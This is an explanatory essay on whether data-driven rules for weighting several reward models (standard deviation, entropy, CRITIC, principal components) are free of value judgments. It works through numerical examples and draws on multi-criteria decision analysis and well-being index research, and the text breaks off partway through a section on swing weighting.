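# Do data-driven weights for combining reward models contain value judgments?

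## What a weight does, and what it would mean for it to be neutral

A reward model is a program that scores an AI system's answer to a prompt, giving higher numbers to answers that are better in some respect. Developers use these scores to train language models, making the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. They usually want more than one quality from an answer, so many of them use several reward models, often alongside programmed checks, such as whether the code runs or the final number is right. They multiply each score by a weight, which sets how much that quality counts, and then add up the results.

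Developers can pick the weights by hand or ask people which trade-offs they would accept (elicited weights). They can also compute the weights from the scores alone, using how widely the scores vary, how they correlate or how far the reward models agree. Proponents describe such data-driven weights as automatic, objective or free of tuning. The question is whether a weight computed by a formula is free of value judgments. This question is older in economics, where it concerns indices of well-being, and in multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA), the field that studies how to rank options judged on several criteria.

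### Several rewards, one number

*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) lists helpfulness, harmlessness, factual accuracy and creativity as qualities a developer might want. The team trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, using separate sets of human judgments. The Chinese company DeepSeek combined more kinds of reward to train its reasoning model R1. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), one programmed check rewarded correct answers to mathematics and coding problems, another rewarded answers in the required format, and the team added the two "with the same weight". For general requests, the team trained a helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers and a safety model on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled "safe" or "unsafe". It also added a reward for staying in one language, because the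 model tended to mix English and Chinese.

The standard way to combine rewards, as *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) sets it out, is a weighted sum:

total = w₁ × r₁ + w₂ × r₂ + … + wₙ × rₙ

where each r is a reward and each w its weight. Take two answers to the same question. Answer A scores 8 for helpfulness and 3 for safety; answer B scores 5 for each.

| | Helpfulness | Safety | Total with weights 1 and 1 | Total with weights 1 and 2 | Total with weights 1 and 1, safety in half-points |
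|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 8 | 3 | 11 | 14 | 14 |
| Answer B | 5 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 15 |

With both weights at 1, A wins, because B is two points safer but three points less helpful. With a weight of 2 on safety, each point of safety makes up for two points of helpfulness, and B wins. The safety weight divided by the helpfulness weight is the exchange rate, the number of points of helpfulness that one point of safety makes up for. Only this ratio affects the ranking, since doubling both weights doubles both totals and leaves their order unchanged.

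The last column returns to weights of 1 and 1 but counts safety in half-points, so 3 becomes 6 and 5 becomes 10. The answers are the same, but B now wins, with the same totals that doubling the safety weight produced. Changing a reward's unit changes the exchange rate just as changing its weight does, so a weight of 1 on safety has no meaning until someone defines a point of safety. Moving the zero point doesn't affect the ranking, because adding 100 to every safety score raises both totals by 100.

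Mismatched units are common. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to call software tools, using a format reward that is either 0 or 1 and a correctness reward that ranges from −3 to 3. If the two are simply added, going from broken to perfect format counts one sixth as much as going from the worst correctness score to the best. That rate may be sensible, but it comes from the ranges of the two scales, so "equal weights" describes it poorly.

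### Why a reward score has no natural unit or zero

A programmer who writes a check at least chooses its scale. The scale of a learned reward model comes out of its training. The most common kind learns from pairs: a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and the reward model learns scores that predict the picks. The link between scores and picks is the Bradley–Terry model, which Zermelo introduced in 1929, which Bradley and Terry formalised in 1952, and which sports analysts use to rank players. For answers a and b with scores r(a) and r(b),

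P(rater prefers a to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 point gives 73%, and a lead of 2.2 points gives 90%.

The formula uses only the difference between the scores. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same constant to every score doesn't change any probability, so no amount of data can determine which score should count as zero. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that statisticians set the zero by convention, for instance by requiring the scores to sum to zero. For reward models, raters compare answers only within a prompt, so the constant can also differ from one prompt to the next, as Wang and colleagues note. Scores of 4 on a medical question and on a request for a poem therefore don't necessarily represent the same quality.

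Doubling every score does change the probabilities, so the scores have a definite unit, but that unit depends on how consistent the raters are. Fang and colleagues describe an equivalent way to write the model, in which each answer has a fixed utility, random noise of a standard size is added to it, and the answer with the higher total wins the comparison. A one-point lead is therefore measured relative to that noise. If raters become less consistent, the learned scores move closer together, even though the raters may care about quality as much as before. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), doubling the noise in simulated raters' choices is equivalent to halving every difference in quality, so a pair they labelled correctly 90% of the time is labelled correctly only 75% of the time. On the Bradley–Terry scale, that lead shrinks from 2.2 points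 to 1.1.

Suppose one team judges helpfulness carefully and another judges safety when tired. The safety scores span a narrower range, so safety has less influence in an equally weighted sum, even though nobody decided that it should. An analyst cannot correct for the raters' fatigue from their choices alone. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that, without further assumptions, a small difference in quality can produce the same choices as a large one to which the raters paid little attention.

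The problem eases when the same people choose between answers that differ on both qualities at once. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) shows that, if the comparisons are varied enough, these choices determine the ratios between the weights, which are the exchange rates between the qualities. The choices don't determine the overall size of the weights, because multiplying all the weights and the noise by the same number leaves every choice probability unchanged. The paper sets the size by convention, making the weights sum to one. When developers train a separate reward model for each quality, the training data contains no such choices. The models' scores indicate which answer is safer and which is more helpful, but not how much helpfulness a gain in safety is worth.

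Some reward models, such as DeepSeek's safety model, learn from labels on individual answers. Wang and colleagues observe that such a model's score is the log-odds that an answer is labelled "good", so a score of zero means even odds. But this still doesn't determine how many points of helpfulness one point of that score is worth.

A weighted sum trades one reward against another at the same rate at every level of quality, even when both are Bradley–Terry rewards from equally steady raters. Wang and colleagues object to this with an example. One answer beats a reference answer 90% of the time on each of two qualities, while another beats it 99% of the time on one quality and 45% on the other. In log-odds, the first answer scores 2.2 + 2.2 and the second 4.6 − 0.2, so both total 4.4. If the aim is an answer that is good on both qualities, the balanced one should win, and Wang and colleagues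 propose a transformation of the scores that favours it. They also concede that the goal of alignment has no precise definition, which leaves "no obvious principle" for choosing how to combine rewards.

### Spread, correlation and the GRPO advantage

Data-driven weights are calculated from a few statistics of a comparison set, which is the set of answers whose scores are used. The mean is the average score. The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. Answers A and B above have helpfulness scores of 8 and 5, with a mean of 6.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Their safety scores of 3 and 5 have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1. Multiplying a reward by some number multiplies its standard deviation by the same number and its variance, the standard deviation squared, by the square of that number. Razin, Wang and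 colleagues (2025) point this out in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* and add that researchers commonly normalise rewards so that differences in spread reflect more than differences in units.

The usual normalisation is standardising, which subtracts the mean and then divides by the standard deviation. A's helpfulness becomes +1 and B's −1; A's safety becomes −1 and B's +1. Counting safety in half-points makes no difference, because the standard deviation doubles along with the scores. (If every answer has the same score, the standard deviation is zero and the division fails, so *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* defines the result as zero.) Standardising removes both the arbitrary unit and the arbitrary zero, but it also sets a new exchange rate. Dividing a reward by its standard deviation is the same as giving it a weight of one over that standard deviation, so 1 point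 of safety now makes up for 1.5 points of helpfulness, and A and B tie at 0. The figure of 1.5 comes from how far apart these two answers happened to be on each scale.

Correlation measures how closely two rewards move together. It is the average, across answers, of the product of each answer's two standardised scores. It lies between −1 and 1 and does not depend on the units of either reward. It is positive when answers that score high on one reward tend to score high on the other, and negative when they tend to score low on the other.

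Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a training method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, has standardising at its centre. For each prompt the language model writes a group of G answers (64 in that work, 16 in the training of R1), and each answer i receives a reward rᵢ. Its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation over the group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely, more strongly the larger the advantage, within limits on how far one update may move the model. When there are several rewards, developers commonly compute the weighted sum first and then standardise the total. This takes out the unit of the total but leaves the units of the parts inside it, and Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, prove that rescaling a single reward can change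 the order in which GRPO ranks the answers. *BalCapRL* (2026) adds a proof that an answer's advantage depends on its rewards only through their weighted sum. Swap one mix of rewards for another with the same total, and the training signal stays the same, so the exchange rate alone determines which mixes count as equally good.

### Three meanings of "neutral"

A value judgment here is a commitment about what is worth giving up for what. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that rewarding the model for staying in one language slightly lowered its performance. DeepSeek made a value judgment when it kept the reward anyway because people find the result more readable. By contrast, if safety scores vary twice as much as helpfulness scores in some set of answers, that is a fact about those answers.

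People who call data-driven weights neutral may mean that the weights are preference-free, because a formula computes them from scores and nobody has to say whether safety matters more than brevity. Raters' preferences did shape the scores, but calculating the weights requires no further preferences. Or they may mean that the weights are reproducible, so that any two analysts who apply the same formula to the same data get the same weights, whatever their own opinions. The strongest meaning is that the weights are uncommitted, so that people can use them without taking a position on how much one quality is worth in terms of another.

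A rule can have some of these properties without the others. For example, a rule could weight each reward by the number of letters in its name. This uses nobody's preferences, and anyone can check the result. But it gives helpfulness a weight of 11 and safety a weight of 6, so whoever trains a model with those weights accepts a loss of 11 points of safety in exchange for a gain of 6 points of helpfulness. Weights drawn at random are also preference-free, but they aren't reproducible. If a fixed formula turns the replies to a published survey into weights, anyone can reproduce them, but they depend on the respondents' preferences.

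Every weighted sum of reward models sets an exchange rate between their scores. Data-driven weights derive that rate from the spread, correlation or agreement of the scores, so they need no survey, and anyone with the scores can recompute them. Critics can accept all of this and still object, because the dispute is over whether such a rate amounts to a judgment of worth and, if it does, who made it.

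Some researchers think data is a better source of weights than opinion. *Optimizing Data-driven Weights In Multidimensional Indexes* (2025) lists arbitrary weights among the main drawbacks of composite indices, particularly weights based on the opinions of researchers or survey respondents. In *Weights in Multidimensional Indices of Well-Being*, Decancq and Lugo (2010) sort eight ways of setting weights into data-driven, normative and hybrid classes. They hold that setting weights reflects value judgments, because weights help determine how much of one dimension offsets another, and that the weights should respect the preferences of the people concerned. Ichihara and colleagues defend giving each reward the same variance on the grounds that all the rewards then contribute evenly and nobody needs to tune their scales by hand. A more modest defence of data-driven weights is that they use the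 scores only to correct for matters of fact, such as two reward models measuring the same thing or one of them being mostly noise, and not to judge what each reward is worth. This defence succeeds only if the spread, correlation or agreement of the scores is good evidence of those facts.

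## The case for objective weights, and how the main rules compute them

Analysts who rank power plants, suppliers or countries were computing weights from data long before reward models existed. They start from a table with a row for each option and a column for each criterion. With reward models, the options are the answers and the criteria are the rewards. MCDA writers call weights computed from this table alone "objective", and weights that people supply "subjective". Hwang and Yoon set out entropy weighting in 1981. In 1982 Zeleny proposed measuring a criterion's importance by its "contrast intensity", or how sharply the options differ on it. In 1995 Diakoulaki, Mavrotas and Papayannakis introduced CRITIC ("criteria importance through intercriteria correlation"), which also uses the correlations between criteria.

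### Why take weights from the data

One argument for these rules starts with criteria on which all the options score the same. If every answer scores 0.85 for safety, then safety adds the same amount to every total, whatever its weight, and cannot affect which answer wins. Supporters generalise that the more the options differ on a criterion, the more it helps to tell them apart, and so the more weight it should get. Danielson (2023), in *Surrogate Weight Research Directions in MCDA*, gives this as the rationale for entropy weighting, but adds that such rules assume that all variation is valuable. That assumption is needed to argue that a criterion on which scores vary little should get little weight, but not to show that a criterion on which they don't vary has no effect on the ranking.

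Another argument for objective weights is that they can account for duplicate criteria. Suppose a developer gives equal weight to three reward models, one for safety and two that both measure helpfulness under different names. Helpfulness then has two thirds of the weight, though nobody chose that. A rule that lowers the weight of highly correlated criteria can correct this even if nobody notices the overlap.

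Other arguments for objective weights are about the problems with asking people for weights. Danielson notes that stating exact trade-offs is mentally demanding, especially with many or unfamiliar criteria. The analytic hierarchy process (AHP), a popular elicitation method, asks people to compare the importance of every pair of criteria. Wolny (2025), in *Comparison of Key Weighting Methods in Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*, warns that the number of comparisons rises rapidly and that tired respondents become inconsistent. With n criteria there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 3 criteria require 3 comparisons, 10 require 45 and 17 require 136. *Iterative Random Weight EC-TOPSIS Method for Ranking Companies on Social Media* (2025) objects that elicited weights depend too heavily on the experts. When there is no one to ask, Danielson accepts entropy or CRITIC weights as a starting point.

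These are reasons to doubt any one set of elicited weights, but they don't show that weights computed from the data would be better. Danielson describes how researchers usually test approximate weights. They invent decision problems with known "true" weights, give each method only partial information about them, and count how often it picks the option that ranks first under the true weights. An error in such a test is a departure from somebody's preferences, so anyone who calls elicited weights unreliable in this sense accepts that weights should match preferences.

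Another remedy still uses preferences but asks people only to rank the criteria by importance, which they can often do even when they can't state exact trade-offs. The rank order centroid method turns this ranking into weights by averaging all the sets of weights consistent with it. With three criteria, the weights are 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11. Danielson reports that Barron and Barrett (1996) found that this method led to better decisions than equal weights across many random test problems.

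The last argument is that anyone can check a formula. Meng (2025), in *2025 Southeast Asia Eleven Nations Influence Index Report*, complains that international indices often rely on expert scoring and lack transparency and reproducibility, and offers a "fully data-driven" ranking instead. Linh, Son and Thao (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Weighting Methods on the Stability of Scores*, write that objective rules are the most widely adopted kind "due to their impartial nature". Wolny describes entropy weighting as "fully objective". AI researchers have adopted both the rules and the vocabulary. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026), which rates the benchmarks that developers use to test language models, combines three scores for each benchmark with CRITIC, which it calls "an objective weighting approach".

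These rules are preference-free and reproducible, but "impartial" also suggests that the weights don't favour one criterion over another without good reason. Looking at how the formulas affect the exchange rates helps us judge whether this is true.

### Weights from spread: standard deviation and entropy

Suppose a developer scores four answers to one prompt for helpfulness, correctness and safety. The right-hand columns show the same scores after rescaling, which is explained below.

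| Answer | Helpfulness | Correctness | Safety | Helpfulness, rescaled | Correctness, rescaled | Safety, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 |

A is the most helpful and most correct answer but the least safe, and C is the safest. D is worse than C on all three rewards, so no set of positive weights can rank it first, which leaves A, B and C to choose from.

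The simplest rule makes each weight proportional to the reward's standard deviation σ:

wⱼ = σⱼ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σₙ)

pymcdm, a Python library for MCDA, includes this formula among its objective rules and explains that it gives little weight to a criterion on which the options score alike. The standard deviations here are 0.27 for helpfulness, 0.25 for correctness and 0.04 for safety. The weights are therefore 0.48, 0.46 and 0.06, and A beats B by 0.89 to 0.75.

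This rule does the opposite of standardising, which makes a reward with little spread count for more per point. If the developer standardised these three rewards and added them, safety would have 78% of the weight per original point, compared with 6% under standard-deviation weights. Both procedures use only the data and the same statistic.

Analysts usually rescale the scores before they compute weights, so that a criterion measured in dollars doesn't swamp one measured in percentages. The common method is min–max rescaling, which gives the lowest score on each criterion a value of 0 and the highest a value of 1:

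r = (x − min) / (max − min)

Rescaling stretches safety's range of 0.10 and helpfulness's range of 0.7 to the same length. The standard deviations become 0.38, 0.42 and 0.36, and the weights become 0.33, 0.36 and 0.31, so safety now has almost a third of the weight. A still wins, but only by 0.69 to 0.66. Mukhametzyanov (2021), in *Specific Character of Objective Methods for Determining Weights of Criteria*, recommends this rescaling for standard-deviation weights because it gives every criterion the same range, so the standard deviation reflects only how the scores are distributed within that range.

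Entropy weighting borrows a measure from Claude Shannon's theory of information. Entropy is highest when a quantity is divided evenly and lowest when one part has everything. In the version that pymcdm gives, the analyst first converts the scores on each criterion into shares of their total:

pᵢⱼ = xᵢⱼ / (x₁ⱼ + x₂ⱼ + … + xₘⱼ)

where xᵢⱼ is the score of option i on criterion j, and m is the number of options. The entropy of the criterion is

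Eⱼ = −(p₁ⱼ ln p₁ⱼ + p₂ⱼ ln p₂ⱼ + … + pₘⱼ ln pₘⱼ) / ln m

Dividing by ln m makes the highest possible value 1, which occurs when every option has the same score. The weight is the shortfall from 1, as a fraction of all the shortfalls:

wⱼ = (1 − Eⱼ) / ((1 − E₁) + (1 − E₂) + … + (1 − Eₙ))

For helpfulness, the shares of answers A to D are 0.41, 0.32, 0.18 and 0.09, and the entropy is 0.907. For correctness, the entropy is 0.932. For safety, the shares range only from 0.235 to 0.265, and the entropy is 0.9994. These entropies fall short of 1 by 0.0926, 0.0676 and 0.0006, so the weights are 0.576 for helpfulness, 0.420 for correctness and 0.004 for safety. Answer A wins with a score of 0.90 to 0.74.

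Safety's weight is so much lower than under the standard-deviation rule because entropy weighting roughly squares the differences in spread. When scores vary only moderately, the shortfall 1 − E is approximately

(σ / mean)² / (2 ln m)

Relative to their means, helpfulness scores vary about 11.5 times as much as safety scores. Squaring that gives a ratio of about 130, close to the actual ratio of 143 between the two weights. Because this formula uses the mean, the weight also depends on where a scale has its zero, so adding a constant to every safety score would change the weight. Bradley–Terry rewards have no natural zero. Some are also negative, and the logarithm of a negative number is undefined, so the analyst has to transform the scores first.

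Many analysts transform the scores anyway. Mukhametzyanov's standard version of entropy weighting starts with min–max rescaling, which raises safety's weight from 0.004 to 0.29. In Mukhametzyanov's own example, with eight options and five criteria, the weight of one criterion is 0.61 without rescaling, 0.22 with min–max rescaling and 0.08 with a third method. Mukhametzyanov concludes that whoever chooses the transformation can manipulate the weights.

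Work on reward models also uses the word "entropy" for a weighting method with nearly the opposite effect. *ENCORE* (2025) has a language model rate answers against a set of safety rules, trains a reward model to predict the ratings, and gives less weight to rules whose ratings have high entropy. Here, entropy describes how a rule's ratings are distributed over the rating scale. If every answer gets the same rating, the entropy is zero and the rule gets the highest possible weight, whereas MCDA entropy weighting would give it none. ENCORE also has a different rationale. On two datasets of human preferences, safety rules with higher rating entropy were less accurate, so ENCORE treats high entropy as a sign of unreliability. Researchers can test that claim against human choices.

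### Weights from correlation: CRITIC and the first principal component

Neither spread rule accounts for how the criteria relate to each other. In the example, helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.98, so they rank and space the four answers almost identically. Safety has a correlation of −0.77 with helpfulness and −0.82 with correctness.

CRITIC multiplies a criterion's spread by a measure of its conflict with the other criteria. The analyst rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1, computes each criterion's standard deviation σⱼ and its correlation ρⱼₖ with every other criterion k, and then calculates

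Cⱼ = σⱼ × (sum over k of (1 − ρⱼₖ))

wⱼ = Cⱼ / (C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ)

The term 1 − ρ is 0 for a perfect duplicate, 1 for an unrelated criterion and 2 for a criterion that always moves the opposite way. In the example of the developer with two identical helpfulness models and a safety model, suppose that safety is unrelated to helpfulness and all three models have the same spread. The conflict terms then add up to 1 for each helpfulness model and 2 for safety, so the weights are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. Helpfulness gets half the total weight, as if the developer had used one model for it. Supporters of CRITIC want this result, and *Benchmark Health Index* similarly argues for CRITIC over entropy weighting on the grounds that the weights should reflect the independent information in each dimension.

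In the four-answer example, the conflict terms add up to 1.79 for helpfulness, 1.83 for correctness and 3.59 for safety. Multiplying these totals by the rescaled standard deviations, then dividing each product by the sum of the products, gives weights of 0.25, 0.28 and 0.47. With these weights applied to the rescaled scores, B ranks first with 0.60, followed by C with 0.59, A with 0.53 and D with 0.28.

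Safety gets this weight partly because of the rescaling and partly because of the correlations. Without rescaling, the CRITIC formula would give safety only 0.12, and A would win. Rescaled spread alone would give safety 0.31. The correlation term raises that weight both because safety is distinct from the other rewards and because it is negatively correlated with them. Mukhametzyanov argues that a negative correlation shouldn't raise a weight, and proposes using the size of each correlation and ignoring its sign. This change lowers safety's weight only slightly, to 0.45, and B still wins.

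Principal component analysis looks for what the criteria have in common. It starts with standardised scores z and finds the weights that make the weighted sum vary as much as possible across the options:

choose w₁, …, wₙ to maximise the variance of w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ, with w₁² + … + wₙ² = 1

Without the condition on the squares, larger weights would always give more variance. The solution is the leading eigenvector of the correlation matrix, and the resulting sum is the first principal component. The method makes most sense when a single underlying quality drives all the criteria, as when several exam papers test one skill. Each paper is then a noisy measure of the skill, and the component summarizes the papers well. Wolny notes that the method is mainly used in composite indicators, such as sustainability indices, and lists high objectivity and resistance to redundancy among its advantages.

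The claim about redundancy doesn't hold for weights taken from the first component alone. That component captures the variation that models share, and duplicates share all of their variation. With the two identical helpfulness models and the unrelated safety model, it gives the two copies equal weights and safety a weight of zero, whereas CRITIC gives safety half the total weight.

For the four answers, the first component has weights of 0.59 on helpfulness, 0.60 on correctness and −0.55 on safety, and it captures 91% of the variation in the standardised scores. A scores highest, with 2.2 against 0.9 for B. Part of A's lead comes from being the least safe answer, since a low safety score multiplied by a negative weight adds to the total. The calculation is correct, because the best one-number summary of how these answers differ runs from "helpful, correct and less safe" to "unhelpful, incorrect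 and safer". But it doesn't determine which end is good. Reversing all three signs gives the same variance and would put A last, so someone has to decide that helpfulness is good before the component can rank the answers.

Some analysts, such as Meng, use the absolute value of each weight when turning components into an index, so that every indicator counts positively. If the developer did the same with the first component here, safety's weight would change from −0.55 to +0.55, or 32% of the total. This avoids penalising safe answers, but the result is no longer the summary that captures the most variation, which was the reason for using the method.

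### When the rules disagree

The four rules give the following results. The weights in each row apply to the scores named in the second column.

| Rule | Scores | Helpfulness | Correctness | Safety | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | Original | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.06 | A |
| Standard deviation | Rescaled | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.31 | A |
| Entropy | Original | 0.576 | 0.420 | 0.004 | A |
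| Entropy | Rescaled | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.29 | A |
| CRITIC | Rescaled | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.47 | B |
| First principal component | Standardised | 0.59 | 0.60 | −0.55 | A |

The rules all use the same twelve numbers, but they disagree more than the column of winners shows. In original points, one point of safety makes up for about 13 points of helpfulness under CRITIC and for 0.007 points under entropy weighting on the original scores. These exchange rates differ by a factor of almost 1,900, and under the first principal component the rate has the opposite sign.

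On the rescaled scores, if helpfulness and correctness share the remaining weight equally, A wins when safety's weight is below 0.36, B wins between 0.36 and 0.48, and C wins above 0.48. A developer who cared mainly about safety would choose C, which none of the rules ranks first. These thresholds also show how precise elicited weights would need to be. Panel members whose weights for safety ranged from 0.10 to 0.30 would differ by up to a factor of three, but would all choose A.

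Published comparisons show similar differences. Linh and colleagues ranked eight energy technologies on 17 criteria, using entropy weighting and two other objective rules, MEREC and SPC. MEREC weights a criterion by how much the overall scores change without it, and SPC uses distances from the midpoint of each criterion's range. The weight of safety risk was 0.07 under entropy weighting, 0.12 under MEREC and 0.49 under SPC. The weight of carbon dioxide emissions was 0.05, 0.20 and 0.008, respectively. When the technologies were ranked by a simple weighted sum, biomass came first with MEREC and geothermal energy came first with the other two rules. Hydropower ranged from second to seventh.

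Linh and colleagues favour entropy weighting because it gave the most stable results. They measured stability by the ratio between the best and worst total scores, which was 2.0 under entropy weighting and 66 under SPC. A small ratio means the totals are close together, whether or not the weights are appropriate.

Sometimes the disagreement makes little difference to the final choice. In Mukhametzyanov's example with eight options, CRITIC gives one criterion a weight of 0.32, while the entropy and standard-deviation rules give it 0.21. All three rules still rank the same option first, and only the runner-up changes.

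One practical response to this disagreement is to apply several rules and check whether the conclusion changes. *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings Across Learning Tasks* (2026) does this for models that convert text into lists of numbers, weighting the test datasets by several methods, including equal weights, MEREC and CRITIC. If a model ranks first under all of them, its lead does not depend on which of these methods is chosen.

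Agreement between the rules doesn't show that they are right, because they can share a mistaken assumption. *Implicit and hybrid methods for attribute weighting in multi-attribute decision-making* (Pena, Nápoles and Salgueiro, 2021) describes a couple with $100,000 to spend on an apartment. The options cost $70,000, $90,000 and $100,000, and the couple would like money left for furniture. In the review's assessment, price should matter most and the couple should take the cheapest apartment. Entropy, standard-deviation and CRITIC weights, and a fourth rule that like CRITIC combines spread and correlation, all gave price the lowest weight, between 0.025 and 0.136. They all ranked the $90,000 apartment first and the cheapest one last. The apartments differed much more in their distance from work and services than in price, and every rule treated that larger difference as a sign of importance.

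Other analysts average the rules. Meng's index of eleven Southeast Asian countries takes the mean of entropy, CRITIC and principal-component weights. The rules conflict over gross domestic product. Entropy weighting gives it by far the highest weight because Indonesia's economy is so much larger than the others, while CRITIC gives it less weight because it correlates with trade and foreign investment. After averaging, economic indicators have 35–40% of the total weight. Meng then changed individual weights by 20% in either direction and found that the top three countries kept their ranks, while Thailand, Vietnam and the Philippines swapped ranks with one another. This is useful evidence about small errors in the weights, but entropy and CRITIC weights can differ by a factor of more than 100, as they do for safety in the four-answer example.

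The method of combining the weights matters too. Entropy gives safety a weight of 0.004 on the original scores and CRITIC gives it 0.47, so the arithmetic mean is 0.24. Taking the geometric mean for each reward and rescaling the weights to sum to one gives safety 0.06. Multiplying the two weights for each reward and rescaling in the same way gives it 0.007. Mukhametzyanov discusses these and other ways of combining weights and observes that no formal rule determines which one to use.

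### Mixing data-driven and elicited weights

Many supporters of objective weights don't propose to use them alone. Danielson writes that they measure "information content, not value", and that analysts therefore often combine them with people's judgments. Typically, the analyst sets initial weights by entropy and then adjusts them in response to stakeholders. Pena and colleagues reviewed 20 methods and found that the most coherent ones derive weights from both the data and some information about preferences. Claiming that objective weights are useful alongside people's judgments is much weaker than claiming that they are impartial, and it addresses the complaint that the rules ignore what people want.

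There are two common ways to mix the weights. The analyst can take a weighted average, in which λ is the share given to the panel of people who supplied the elicited weights:

mixed weight = λ × elicited weight + (1 − λ) × data-driven weight

The analyst can instead multiply each criterion's elicited weight by its data-driven weight and then rescale the products to sum to one, a method that also goes back to Hwang and Yoon. The idea is that a criterion should count heavily only if people care about it and the options differ on it.

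Suppose a panel gives safety a weight of 0.6 and the other two rewards 0.2 each, all applied to the rescaled scores. These weights alone would rank C first, while the entropy weights for the rescaled scores would rank A first. If the analyst averages the two sets of weights, A wins when the panel's share λ is below 21%, B wins between 21% and 61%, and C wins above 61%. Every answer that could reasonably come first does so at some value of λ, so the winner depends on the analyst's choice of λ, although the weights were supposed to determine it.

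Multiplication has no λ to choose, but the result is very sensitive to the version of the rule. The panel's 0.6 for safety falls to 0.012 when combined with the entropy weights from the original scores, but only to 0.55 with those from the rescaled scores. Multiplication also counts the two sets of weights equally, though an analyst who wanted a different balance could raise either set to a power first.

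When two surveys estimate the same quantity, the standard way to combine them gives more weight to the survey with the smaller error. This method could set the proportion for mixing weights from two panels asked about the same trade-offs. It can't do so for a panel and an entropy formula unless the formula's output is also an estimate, however noisy, of how much each criterion is worth, and Danielson's distinction between information and value implies that it isn't. A developer could instead pick the proportion whose rankings best match people's choices between whole answers, but then those people's preferences determine the mix. Otherwise, someone must decide how much patterns in the scores should override the panel's priorities, and nothing in the table of scores can justify that decision.

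## The case that only preferences can set weights

Critics of data-driven weights object to the formulas even when they are used without a panel's weights. They argue that a weight represents how much of one thing someone would give up for another, and that a table of scores doesn't contain that information. Decision analysts reached this view by working out what a weight means, while economists who measure well-being started by asking what could justify one.

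### Why a weight needs a range

Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, defines a value trade-off as how much gain on one objective compensates for a loss on another, and describes 12 mistakes people often make in setting one. Many people instead ask how important each criterion is. Parnell and Trainor (2009), in *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives*, say this question is inadequately defined because "importance" has no mathematical definition. They quote several textbooks that agree, including Hammond, Keeney and Raiffa (1999), who wrote that it makes no sense to call one objective more important than another without considering how much the options vary on each.

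Suppose a panel member says that safety is three times as important as helpfulness, and the analyst gives the two rewards weights of 3 and 1 on scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In the four-answer example, safety runs from 0.80 to 0.90 and helpfulness from 0.2 to 0.9. On the original scales, the weights are therefore 30 for safety (3 ÷ 0.10) and about 1.4 for helpfulness (1 ÷ 0.7), so one point of safety makes up for 21 points of helpfulness.

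If someone adds a fifth answer with a safety score of 0.10, the range of safety scores widens from 0.10 to 0.80. With the same weights of 3 and 1, one point of safety then makes up for only 2.6 points of helpfulness. The panel member said the same thing both times but can't have meant both exchange rates.

The meaning of a weight on rescaled scores therefore depends on the range. If every point of a reward is worth the same, the correct weight is proportional to

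vⱼ × (bestⱼ − worstⱼ)

where vⱼ is what one point of reward j is worth. The table of scores supplies the range in brackets but not vⱼ.

Analysts in this tradition conclude that vⱼ has to come from a trade-off that someone accepts. This conclusion also assumes that a gain makes up for a loss only if the people concerned, or whoever decides for them, would accept the exchange. Someone who believes in moral facts could reply that vⱼ depends on those facts and not on anyone's preferences. But this wouldn't justify data-driven weights, since the scores don't contain moral facts either.

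The range argument partly overlaps with the supporters' case for weighting by spread. The British government's guidance for its analysts, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), gives the example of a family buying a car. Safety matters a great deal to them, but if all the cars are about equally safe, it should get a low weight. A rule based on spread would also give it a low weight. Under the guidance, though, the weight also depends on how much the stakeholders care about the gap between the best and worst options.

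An analyst who leaves that out and weights each reward by its range alone is in effect setting every vⱼ in the formula to 1. Rescaling divides each reward's scores by its range, so weighting by the range cancels the rescaling and leaves a plain sum of the original scores. One point of safety then counts as much as one point of helpfulness, whatever a point on each scale represents.

### Swing weighting

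Decision analysts avoid the question about importance by asking people to compare "swings", which are moves from the worst score on a criterion to the best. For the four answers, the panel first imagines an answer with the worst score in the table on every reward, which means 0.2 for helpfulness, 0.3 for correctness and 0.80 for safety. It then chooses which one of these scores it would raise to the best level in the table, and gives that swing 100 points. It rates the other swings against this one, so a swing worth half as much gets 50. Dividing each swing's points by the total gives the weights.

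Here are the results for two imaginary panels:

| Reward | Swing | First panel's points | First panel's weight | Second panel's points | Second panel's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.2 to 0.9 | 60 | 0.30 | 40 | 0.20 |
| Correctness | 0.3 to 0.9 | 100 | 0.50 | 60 | 0.30 |
| Safety | 0.80 to 0.90 | 40 | 0.20 | 100 | 0.50 |

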